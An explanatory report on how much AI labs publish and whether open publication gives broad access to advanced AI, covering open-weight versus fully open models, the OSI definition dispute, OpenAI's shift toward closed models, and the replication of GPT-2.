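# Open AI research labs and the limits of open publication as a route to broad access to advanced AI

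## What AI labs publish and what broad access means

An AI lab is an organisation, commercial or not, that trains AI models and does the research behind them. Some labs publish much of what they make, including research papers, code and, in many cases, trained models that anyone can download. Others sell access to their models and keep the rest private. People who favour publication usually argue that it lets others check and extend the work, and that a technology open to everybody cannot end up belonging to a few. Some labs, OpenAI among them, started out with a promise of that kind. Whether publication can fulfil that promise depends on which parts of a system a lab releases and on what "broad access" means, and people use both "open" and "access" loosely.

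### The parts of an AI system

A language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots, begins as an architecture, a mathematical structure full of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer feeds text through this structure and corrects the numbers a little each time, until the model predicts text well. The final numbers are the weights. A lab also ends up with much besides the weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) lists these items and describes what each would let an outsider do.

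A research paper describes what a lab tried and what worked, so a competent team can attempt the same thing, though they may well fail. Krakovna (2016) pointed out in *Clopen AI* that researchers can struggle to reproduce a result from the paper alone, because so much depends on hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training begins. Publishing the training code removes some of that guesswork. Anyone with the code, suitable data and enough computing power can run the lab's own procedure, and if the lab includes its tuned hyperparameters, they can also skip an expensive search for good settings.

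An outsider who has the training data, architecture and code can train the model again. The data is also useful without retraining, because outsiders can read it to see what the model learned from. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) cites earlier inspections in which researchers found that training sets contained test questions and that filters had removed a disproportionate amount of text associated with minority identities.

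Anyone who has a model's weights can run it or fine-tune it (train it a little further on a smaller set of data to change what it does), provided they also have its architecture. Seger and colleagues say both take very little computing power. The lab has already paid for the original training, which is the expensive part, so most people who want an open model want its weights first.

Evaluation results are a model's scores on tests of ability and safety. They help outsiders choose between models, but they are hard to interpret without the training data, because a model trained on the test questions will score well on them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 large developers and found that none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

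Labs also have tacit knowledge, which their researchers and engineers have learned from practice and mostly never written down. Seger and colleagues describe it as often very helpful, and sometimes necessary, for training advanced models. A lab can publish a little of it. For example, when Meta released its OPT model in May 2022, it included the logbook of the training run (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*).

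### Open-weight, fully open and closed models

Most model releases are one of three kinds. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the developer publishes nothing else. Examples include Meta's Llama models, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The developer of a fully open model also publishes the training data, training code and documentation, so that others can study and rebuild the model. The best-known examples are OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, is available only through its owner's app or programming interface.

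Some models fall between these categories. Lambert, who helped build OLMo, places Nvidia's Nemotron models somewhere between open-weight and fully open, because Nvidia releases a good amount of the training data but not all. A single company can also take more than one approach. OpenAI, whose main models are closed, released the weights of gpt-oss in 2025 under a permissive licence but withheld the information behind its training, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes.

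Many developers call all of this "open source", a term from software, where it refers to source code, the text that programmers write and a computer turns into a working program. Anyone who has the source code can read it, change it and rebuild the program. The term fits weights poorly, because people can run and alter them but nobody can tell from them how they were produced. The European Open Source AI Index, a database that grades models by openness, calls weights "the most inscrutable component".

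### The Open Source AI Definition and the dispute over data

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has defined open source software for nearly three decades. It released a definition of open source AI on 28 October 2024 after two years of work, as BigDATAwire's *OSI Open AI Definition Stops Short of Requiring Open Data* (2024) reported. The definition requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. The developer must release the weights, the code for training and for preparing the data, and "data information" so that people can exercise these freedoms. Tech Brew's *A new definition of open source AI could clarify an industry debate* (2024) reported that a draft required this information to be enough for a skilled person to recreate a substantially equivalent system from the same or similar data.

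The data itself is another matter. In the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the duty depends on which of four classes the data falls into:

- Open data, which anyone may copy and reshare. The developer must share it.
- Public data, which others can inspect for as long as it stays online. The developer must say in full where to find it.
- Obtainable data, including data for sale. The same duty applies.
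- Data that the developer cannot share, such as medical records. The developer must describe it closely enough for, say, a hospital to assemble a dataset of identical structure from its own patients.

Volunteers tested the definition on existing models. Pythia, OLMo, Google's T5 and two models from the LLM360 project passed, while Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed.

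Critics think the OSI requires too little of developers. Their main argument, as Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) report in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, is that weights encode statistical properties of the training data, so the data plays the role of source code in ordinary software. A related argument is based on the freedom to study. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* applies it to social scientists' work, arguing that studying a model in any meaningful sense involves understanding the data or the procedures behind it.

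The Open Source Initiative answers that people who modify a trained model do not normally edit the training data, and that its volunteers rated the training and data-processing code as more important for this. All Things Open sets out the initiative's legal argument: European copyright exceptions let developers train on protected text but not redistribute it, so requiring developers to publish training data would limit open source AI to smaller datasets than its closed rivals use and rule out models trained on medical data.

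Much of this disagreement is about purpose. The OSI seems right that people can adapt a model very well without the data, but they need it to learn why the model behaves as it does or whether its test scores mean anything. The OSI itself acknowledges that data is important for study. Still, publishing data achieves less than critics tend to assume. Developers sometimes publish only a list of web addresses they don't control, and *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) points out that the material at those addresses can change at any time. Outsiders also can't normally confirm that the published data is the data the developer used. *OPEN-1B* (2026) addresses this second problem by releasing a model with a tool that lets anyone re-run a single training step and check that the result matches the published record bit for bit. The paper presents the model as the first language model open to a full audit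 of this kind, which would mean that users of every earlier fully open model had to take something on trust.

### How much developers publish in practice

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen open releases, and none of them includes the data recipe that the OSI asks for. Critics therefore want the OSI to tighten a standard that the best-known releases already fail to meet. Mozilla chose notable models for the comparison, however, and fully open models exist outside the group that gets most of the attention. In the introduction, Mozilla praises a public consortium in Switzerland that released the weights, data and training code of its national model.

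Islam and Zaman give the most detailed current picture of what AI labs publish. They sorted 41 releases from 17 model families into open-weight models and models whose developers also gave substantial access to code and data, roughly the fully open category. They then scored each release on 24 yes-or-no questions about the main phase of training, such as whether the developer had disclosed the hardware or the sources of the data. They used ChatGPT for a first pass over the documents, and both researchers then checked every answer.

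| What Islam and Zaman looked for | 27 open-weight releases | 14 fully open releases |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 24 | 5.19 | 16.07 |
| Lowest and highest score | 1 and 10 | 14 and 18 |
| Size of the training data | 23 | 14 |
| Access to training code | 0 | 14 |
| Enough information to replicate the data | 0 | 14 |
| Mix of languages in the data | 2 | 0 |
| Mix of subject areas in the data | 0 | 3 |

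Part of the gap arises because access to code and data determined both a model's group and some of its points. The zeros in the open-weight column are still informative, as are the bottom two rows, which show that even developers who open nearly everything seldom state what their data consists of in the form the questions require. Developers also don't reliably disclose more over time. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of neighbouring releases within model families and found that the score fell in 11 and rose in six. DeepSeek's entries fell from 6 points to 3.

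Scores for whole companies also show that a developer can publish its model's weights and still be less transparent than some closed developers. In 2025, Wan and colleagues gave companies an average of about 41 out of 100 on the Transparency Index, which covers a company's practices from data collection to the effects of its products. The average was 58 the year before, but they rewrote the questions in between, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. IBM and AI21 Labs, which publish the weights of their main models, averaged 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which also publish weights and have far more influence, averaged 30, below the mean for a group that includes several closed developers.

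This mismatch between label and content has led to accusations of "openwashing", which means appearing open for marketing purposes while keeping practices proprietary. One motive is reputation, and another is regulation, because the European Union's AI Act in some cases imposes lighter duties on models with an open source licence. The European Open Source AI Index accuses Meta of openwashing. Meta marketed Llama as open source although it had opened very little beyond the weights. Carelessness also accounts for some of the problem. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) audited more than 124,000 chains running from a dataset through a model to an application, and found that only 3.2% of the models with a permissive label included both the full licence text and a notice naming the rights holder. A cautious company that uses any of the others cannot show that it is complying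 with the terms.

Users of these models are often less bothered. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) is a study of r/LocalLLaMA, a forum for people who run models themselves. Its members knew that data and code were missing and argued about it openly, but they judged a release by what they could do with the weights, since they could not retrain a large model themselves. This is fair evidence against the claim that openwashing fools everybody, but it is weaker evidence about regulators and ordinary buyers, who do not follow such forums.

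Another complaint is that open weights leave users dependent on the lab that released them. OpenUK's *The Commons we have not yet created* (2026) compares weights with software under the GPL, a licence that keeps free code free permanently, and argues that without data, method and training code, an open-weight model is a gift that its maker can withdraw. This is slightly overstated, because a lab cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel treat this as the central difficulty in governing weights. But a lab can decline to publish its next model, and people who have only the weights of the last one cannot build the successor from them.

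### Four meanings of democratising AI

Companies that release models often say they are "democratising AI". Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found in *Democratising AI* that the phrase covers four separate aims.

Democratising use means making it easier for many people to use AI. Publishing weights can do this, but so can a cheap or free chatbot, whose owner need not publish anything. Democratising development means helping more people to design and build AI systems. Shared models help, as do computing power, training and organisation. More than 1,000 volunteers worked for a year to build the language model BLOOM, with coordination from the company Hugging Face and money from the French government. Democratising profits means spreading the money that AI earns, through taxes or schemes such as the proposed Windfall Clause, under which a company would commit to giving away a meaningful portion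 of its profits once they exceeded roughly 1% of the world's economic output. Democratising governance means giving more people influence over what labs build, who may use it and on what terms. Legislation can do this, as can citizens' assemblies chosen by lottery.

These aims can conflict. Seger and colleagues give the example of AI for drug discovery. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain from having such a tool, while someone with bad intentions could use it to find new toxins. If a designated group ran it and the resulting medicines reached everyone who needed them, the benefits would spread widely without broad access to the tool. If the public, properly consulted, chose that arrangement, democratic governance would require less democratic use. For this reason they rank governance above the other three aims, whose value depends on whether the people affected want them.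 In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) go further and argue that effectively democratising AI requires democratic governance.

Many supporters of open models would resist that ranking. They worry that any body set up to govern AI would become another small group in charge of it, and they would rather put the technology in everyone's hands. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, defended the release of the company's image generator Stable Diffusion on these grounds, warning against control by "a centralised, unelected entity". Seger and colleagues reply that he was not addressing who ought to make the decision to release it. Both points seem sound, since publishing the weights took control of the copies away from Stability AI, but one company made that choice for everyone.

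Whether open publication gives people broad access to advanced AI depends on what a lab releases and who can use it. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, one of the most capable open-weight models of 2026. It also published test scores, although Mozilla's comparison of K3 with its closed rivals relies mostly on figures that vendors measured themselves. Lambert lists Moonshot's models among those released as weights, separately from models whose developers also release training data and code. The practical knowledge of Moonshot's engineers remains within the company.

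Anyone with suitable hardware can therefore use K3 without Moonshot's continued consent. Other developers can fine-tune it, but they cannot rebuild it or find out what data it was trained on. Under the licence, larger businesses that sell access to hosted copies must negotiate a separate agreement, so Moonshot may receive part of the profit. Downloading the model doesn't give anyone a say in what Moonshot trains next or whether it publishes the result.

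## Why labs open their research and why they close it

Moonshot AI gave away the weights of Kimi K3, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their best models. Labs on both sides usually explain their choice as a matter of principle, which does play some part, but the choice also depends on whom a lab wants to hire, what it sells and how it will pay for its next model. Several labs have changed course when those things changed.

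### Reasons to give research away

A company seems to have good reason to keep its research secret, because competitors can use a published idea without having paid for the work behind it. A company that expects this will do less research. Economists in the tradition of Joseph Schumpeter therefore see a trade-off: monopoly profits make products more expensive now, but the prospect of earning them gives companies a reason to keep inventing.

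AI companies in the 2010s were much more open than this reasoning suggests. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their newest work at conferences, and all four had released software that outsiders could use to build their own systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), offered several explanations for this openness that don't assume altruism.

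One reason for a company to do open research is to maintain what economists call absorptive capacity, the ability to understand and use other people's discoveries. Doing original research maintains that ability even if the company can't own the results. Copying an idea also takes time and effort, so its inventor has a short monopoly even after publishing it. The idea may also make something else the company owns more valuable, much as a software firm can give its program away and sell support for it. Finally, researchers want to publish because papers and conference talks show other employers how good they are. Bostrom thought this motive was probably strongest among the most capable young researchers, so a lab that wants to hire them has a reason to let them publish.

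Some of these explanations give a company a stronger reason to publish than others. Absorptive capacity explains why a company would do research it cannot own, but the company could do that research in secret. The head start shows only that publishing may do the company little harm. Hiring and the sale of related products give it something to gain. Hiring, however, is mainly a reason to publish papers, since a researcher can build a reputation on a good paper even if the company never releases the model. Bostrom's account therefore fits the labs of 2017, which published papers and code, better than it fits a company that gives away a finished model.

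Companies that release weights have given further reasons. When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it argued that outside developers would test the model and find its faults, and that Meta's own teams would learn from how others used it (Fortune, 2023). A popular free model also attracts developers, who write tools for it and get used to working with it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in March 2025 that Llama had been downloaded one billion times, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable*, though the number of people using it was presumably much smaller.

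A free model can also hurt competitors that charge for theirs. Fortune (2025) warned that if a lab releases a powerful model, rivals can copy it, adapt it and turn the lab's main product into a cheap commodity. Meta makes its money from advertising, so it had less to lose. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue the way it would for closed providers. Meta could therefore afford to give away what its rivals sold, but that doesn't prove it set out to harm them.

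More recently, companies have appealed to national standing. In August 2026, Zuckerberg argued in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* that the United States and its allies must lead in open models because these will make up a large share of the AI that the world uses. Chinese companies were ahead at the time. The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) named Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4-Flash as the leaders. Zuckerberg may well believe the argument, but it also supports his requests that the government reduce restrictions on training data and protect distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), which would help Meta commercially.

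Conviction is the hardest motive to assess, because a company has an incentive to present a profitable decision as a principled one. The most useful evidence is whether a lab keeps sharing its research once doing so costs it money.

### Reasons to keep research back

A lab that sells access to a model will lose some customers if they can download it instead. Publishing will also help its competitors, who can study what it publishes and skip some of the work. Zuckerberg wrote in his essay that AI companies copy one another's innovations within months, but that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable" because people want the most advanced model available. If he is right, a lab that delays publication by a few months keeps much of the commercial benefit of secrecy.

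Revenue matters more as training becomes more expensive. A lab with a rich parent company or a generous donor can give its model away and still build the next one, while a lab that depends on sales or outside investors usually needs something to sell. Safety is the other main reason labs close their research. People who download a model may use it to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and Bostrom worried that open publication would intensify a race in which developers cut precautions.

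Bostrom also considered whether society should want labs to be open. A rule that forced every developer to publish would spread existing techniques faster and reduce duplicated work, but it could also reduce investment in new research. He thought that if this slowed progress a great deal, the loss would probably be larger than the gain from cheaper products. He was more optimistic about a single lab that publishes at its own expense, since its rivals could still earn money from their inventions. But he cited an economic model by Gilles Saint-Paul in which, under some assumptions, a philanthropist who gives inventions away drives out so much commercial research that growth falls.

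A single lab of that kind, with donors and no shareholders, already existed when Bostrom's paper came out.

### OpenAI before and after its launch

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and OpenAI's replies to it, made the founders' private emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of them. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that people were almost certainly going to develop AI and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. He suggested a project whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit.

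Altman never proposed to publish everything. In June he wrote that the founders would have "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". In November he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015. *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* (Higginbotham, 2015) reported that its backers would invest $1 billion and that it would make any advances publicly available. The launch announcement, quoted in Nonprofit Quarterly, promised that OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to give AI powers to as many people as possible, so that no small group could have them alone.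 Musk's argument became the best-known justification for the lab.

Even OpenAI's launch announcement contained a reservation, which is missing from the version now on its website. In the copy posted on launch day in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), the passage on distributing AI reads "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The website version (OpenAI, 2015) ends the phrase at "as possible".

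The emails also show how much the founders thought about hiring. Three days before the launch, Musk sent Altman a draft of the announcement's opening paragraphs and wrote, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent," which is the hiring motive Bostrom describes. OpenAI had offered its founding team salaries of $175,000 each and raised them by $100,000 the day after the launch, because the founders had heard that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, was about to make large counteroffers. Greg Brockman, another founder, noted in February 2016 that one colleague had received a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. OpenAI couldn't match that, but it could offer a mission and the freedom to publish.

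### The exchange of January 2016

On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, emailed Musk to say that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous. He linked to "Should AI Be Open?", an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. OpenAI removed the sender's name when it later published the exchange, but a trial exhibit in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) shows that it was Hassabis. He had an interest in the matter because OpenAI was trying to hire from the same small group of researchers as DeepMind.

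Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, summarised the essay for them. The essay is about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system quickly becomes far more capable than people. If this happens and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, a lab that publishes everything makes it easy for somebody unscrupulous with enough hardware to build unsafe AI.

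Sutskever largely accepted the argument. He wrote that it would make sense for the lab to become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed with him, replying "Yup."

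This exchange shows that three weeks after OpenAI's launch, its founders were already planning to close its research, and that they gave safety as the reason. That is hard to reconcile with the view that OpenAI began with a firm commitment to publish and abandoned it once money became available. The founders didn't hide the plan completely. In March 2016, when a fact checker at Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research, Brockman drafted a reply saying that this was the best approach in the short term but might not be later.

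Still, the emails don't fully clear OpenAI. Researchers who joined because of the launch announcement would have expected years of open work, while Sutskever was describing openness partly as a way to recruit them. He also redefined "open" so that OpenAI could qualify without publishing anything, provided that people everywhere benefited from its products. In Seger, Ovadya and colleagues' terms, the lab had moved from democratising AI development to democratising AI use.

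### How training costs changed OpenAI

Safety was the founders' stated reason for closing in 2016, and a year later money became a pressing reason too. OpenAI (2024) says it realised in early 2017 that it would need enormous computing power to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. It estimated the cost at billions of dollars a year. The non-profit has raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, a small fraction of the $1 billion that the founders had announced.

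The founders discussed creating a company that could take investors' money. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and initial control of the board, or a merger with his car company Tesla, and he left in February 2018 after the others refused. OpenAI wrote this history while defending itself against him, so its judgements of his motives deserve some caution. But Musk himself wrote in a December 2018 email that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, which supports the point about cost.

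OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles published in April 2018, said that the lab was publishing most of its AI research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future. The Charter did not mention revenue as a reason to publish less. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary and Microsoft invested $1 billion.

| Model | What OpenAI published | Reasons it gave |
|---|---|---|
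| GPT-2 (2019) | A paper and a small version in February, then larger versions in stages until the full weights came out in November | It delayed the larger versions for fear of misuse, such as fake news |
| GPT-3 (2020) | A detailed paper, with access to the model only through a paid programming interface | Income for research, the difficulty of running so large a model, and control over misuse |
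| GPT-4 (2023) | Test results and an account of safety work, without the model's size, data or training method | Competition and safety |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Weights under a permissive licence, without the training data | Wider access, and an open model made in the United States |

PYMNTS links OpenAI's move to proprietary models with Microsoft's investment, but the timing doesn't fit exactly. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 about four months after the deal, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its bigger move away from openness came with GPT-3, when it had a product to sell.

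In March 2023, Sutskever told The Verge that competition was then a more important reason than safety for withholding the details of GPT-4, though he expected safety to become more important. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so openly, and predicted that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was "just not wise". On this evidence, the founders sincerely expected to close their research for safety reasons, but they closed it as early and as completely as they did largely because of competition and cost.

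Competition later pushed OpenAI partly back toward openness. In January 2025, days after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a strong open-weight reasoning model, Altman wrote on Reddit that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. He added that some colleagues disagreed and that it was not the company's highest priority. In August, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Two days later it released GPT-5, a stronger model, and kept the weights private.

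### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of "stealing a charity" by turning the non-profit he had funded into a business. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. According to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026), OpenAI's lawyers argued that a non-profit board still ran the organisation, that OpenAI had made no commitment to remain a non-profit in return for Musk's $38 million in donations, and that Musk himself had pushed for a for-profit arm and tried to control it.

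On 18 May the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, so they never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Their role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. For the claims to be timely, any harm had to have occurred after August 2021 for the first, August 2022 for the second and November 2021 for the third, as International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) explains.

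Musk called the decision a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. In July, International Business Times reported an appeal in a different case, in which Musk's company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres. For the main suit, the article mentions only his promise to appeal.

### Meta, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek

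Meta had a stronger commercial reason for openness than OpenAI, and for a while it released far more. That began to change in July 2025, when Zuckerberg wrote in a public letter that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, a closed model. Fortune (2026) noted that it was even more restricted than rivals' paid models, because outside companies could use it only if Meta selected them for a private preview.

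Meta has since returned to releasing weights, though not those of its best model. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers, and Zuckerberg wrote that the company would "resume releasing some open source models". It also promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market (Fortune, 2026). On 12 October it announced two stronger closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full. Three days later it released Muse Spark Open, which it called the most capable American open-weight model so far, according to The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition*. The model is large, with 816 billion parameters, or individual weights, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*.

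Like OpenAI in August 2025, Meta gave away a capable model within days of introducing a better one that it kept closed. A lab that does this can win developers and support its country's position while charging for its strongest product. Meta now has more reason to protect such a product than it had in 2024. In his August essay, Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people but also describes an auction in which users will pay for additional computing power. As Meta earns more this way, it can rely less on his earlier argument that free models do not threaten its revenue.

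At Google DeepMind, the dispute is mainly about papers. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, from interviews with current and former researchers, that the lab had made publication harder and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher could not imagine the company now publishing its 2017 transformer papers, which described the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Google DeepMind replied that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. If the researchers' account is right, the lab was holding back mainly to protect its products, whereas Hassabis's 2016 email had argued against openness on safety grounds. The change could also hurt recruitment, as a former employee told the newspaper that being unable to publish could end a researcher's career. Google has continued to release the weights of Gemma, a family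 of smaller models, even while reportedly restricting papers.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, defended openness in an interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024. He said that a closed model gives its owner only a temporary advantage when the technology is changing fast, and that OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He argued that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team and the experience it had built up, so the company would lose nothing important by publishing papers and releasing models. Engineers, he said, took pride in seeing others follow their work. He also thought that China should contribute to the technology after years of benefiting from other countries' inventions, and said that DeepSeek would not become closed.

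Much of this matches Bostrom's account of the head start and of researchers' wish for recognition. Liang's reasoning also depends on his team's tacit knowledge, which a download does not include. If outsiders could obtain that skill from the weights, he would lose much more by publishing them. DeepSeek was also unusually free of commercial pressure when he spoke, because its money came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded. The company has continued to publish weights since then, though its score from Islam and Zaman has fallen because it now discloses less about training.

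### What a release commits a lab to

After Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026, developers who had built products on Llama could keep using Llama, but they could not download the new model or make Meta release its weights. They waited six months for an open version, and by then Meta had moved on to Wonder. OpenAI's users were in a similar position in 2020, when they could freely download the weights of GPT-2 but not those of GPT-3.

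Public promises have done little to change this. OpenAI's launch announcement encouraged publication but didn't guarantee it, and in its Charter the lab said it expected to publish less. Musk's lawsuit was the most serious attempt to hold OpenAI to its founding aims, but even a victory might not have produced more openness. Gold and Delouya report that he wanted OpenAI to return more than $130 billion to its non-profit arm, remove Altman and Brockman from their leadership roles, and undo its corporate restructuring, none of which would have required it to publish a model.

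Zuckerberg acknowledges in his essay that the chief executives of all the leading labs have extensive authority over releases. He says Meta's independent directors will now approve the safety criteria for releasing a model and review whether each release meets them. This lets the board stop a dangerous release but does not oblige the company to publish a safe one. A stronger commitment would probably have to come from whoever pays for the training. A government or donor could make publication of the weights a written condition of its funding. Musk did not do this in 2015, if OpenAI's lawyers are right about the terms of his donations.

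## From a published paper to a working copy

A lab that publishes may release only a paper. Outsiders then have to rebuild the system themselves, and they often fail. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 effort in which a researcher tried to reproduce 255 machine learning papers without the authors' code and succeeded with 162.

Many authors now release code, data or model weights with their papers. Salunkhe and colleagues used an AI classifier to check what came with 687 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. About 33% came with all three, 44% lacked the weights, and 13% lacked the code. The closely watched papers on GPT-2, AlphaFold 3 and DeepSeek-R1 all came with less than the full set.

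### Rebuilding GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2 in February 2019 and released the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, that November. In between, outsiders trained at least two versions of their own. An undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, working alone, described one in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University described another in *OpenGPT-2*.

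Both needed training code, which OpenAI had not released. It had published only code for downloading a small version of the model and generating text with it, as *How To Make Custom AI-Generated Text With GPT-2* describes. The Brown team avoided much of the work by adapting the published code of Grover, another language model. Grover had trained on a similar amount of text, so the team could also keep most of its settings. With OpenAI's own code, they could have checked whether those settings were right.

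The data was harder to reproduce. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three karma (upvotes minus downvotes). Anyone could collect such links, but OpenAI's paper gave few details of how it had cleaned the pages. The Brown team had to guess, and removed near-duplicates, non-English text and anything shorter than 128 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes). OpenAI later released a sample of 260,000 documents, the shortest of which had 40 tokens, so the guess about length was wrong. The team tried several times without success to contact GPT-2's authors about the model and its testing.

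The Munich student was also missing some of the training settings. He didn't know OpenAI's learning rate schedule, meaning how large the corrections to the weights were at each stage of training. He didn't know how OpenAI had used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it relies less on any one of them. He had to guess how OpenAI had joined separate texts together. A wrong guess may let the training run finish but produce a somewhat worse model, and then it is hard to tell which guess caused the problem.

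He estimated that the project took about 200 hours, and much of his account is about getting the hardware to work. He spent hours looking for an error before he found that Google's software had never implemented a documented way of linking several chips. He also replaced the optimiser (the procedure that works out each correction) that he understood OpenAI to have used, because it needed more memory than his chips had. Authors seldom write about problems like these, partly because they depend on the reader's own machines.

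A finished copy still has to be compared with the original. The Brown team could compare its model only with the scores in OpenAI's paper, because OpenAI had not yet released the full weights. The team reported similar perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on most datasets. The Munich student published sample texts but no test scores in his write-up, so it is hard to tell how close he came. The comparison is much easier when the original's weights are public. bkkaggle (2020), in *Best Practices for Finetuning Large Transformer Language models*, trained a copy of the smallest GPT-2, whose weights were already public, and tested both models on the same collection of text. The copy, with about an eighth as much training, had a perplexity of 21, compared with 17 for the original.

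Gokaslan and colleagues estimated that their copy took about $50,000 of cloud computing. They argued that OpenAI's delay made sense only if GPT-2 was hard to copy, and that two master's students with no experience in language modelling had shown it wasn't. They were probably right about the skill required. But Google donated the computing time to them and to the student in Munich, who spent only €600 to €800 of his own money, and few people who wanted GPT-2 in 2019 could count on such a donation.

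### What papers leave out

*What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the knowledge missing from papers into three categories taken from Harry Collins, a sociologist of science.

- Relational knowledge consists of details that authors skip because they expect readers to know the earlier work. A newcomer can often recover it from the code of that earlier work, as the Brown team did with Grover.
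- Somatic knowledge is a practitioner's feel for what is going wrong. People acquire it by running the code, watching it fail and trying again.
- Collective knowledge consists of a field's shared habits, such as the usual ways of preparing data. Li and colleagues think it is the hardest to acquire, since it becomes visible only across many projects.

If they are right, how easily people can copy a lab's work depends partly on what other labs publish. A secretive company's paper becomes easier to reproduce when other groups have released code for similar systems. A lab could also publish a complete and honest paper and still keep an advantage, as Liang Wenfeng expected DeepSeek to do.

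### The falling cost of matching GPT-2

Training a model as capable as GPT-2 has since become a weekend project. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy maintains *nanochat* (2025), a free kit for training small language models, which he and other contributors use to see how quickly they can match the largest GPT-2.

| Training run | Hardware | Time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | 32 Google TPU v3 chips | 168 hours | $43,000 |
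| nanochat, January 2026 | 8 Nvidia H100 chips | 3.04 hours | $73 |
| nanochat, March 2026 | 8 Nvidia H100 chips | 2.02 hours | $48 |

In a note that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy calculated that the January run was 600 times cheaper than the original, which means the cost had fallen by a factor of about 2.5 every year. By March, a run was closer to 900 times cheaper. Better chips account for some of the drop, and openly shared work for some of the rest. For example, the contributors cut the run from 2.76 hours to 2.02 by switching to a dataset from Nvidia.

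Karpathy counts one of these runs as successful if the model beats GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests, and he is free to change the architecture, the data and the settings. This is easier than the Brown team's task in 2019, because nobody has to find out what OpenAI did. It is also the task that matters to most people, who just want a model that works about as well as GPT-2.

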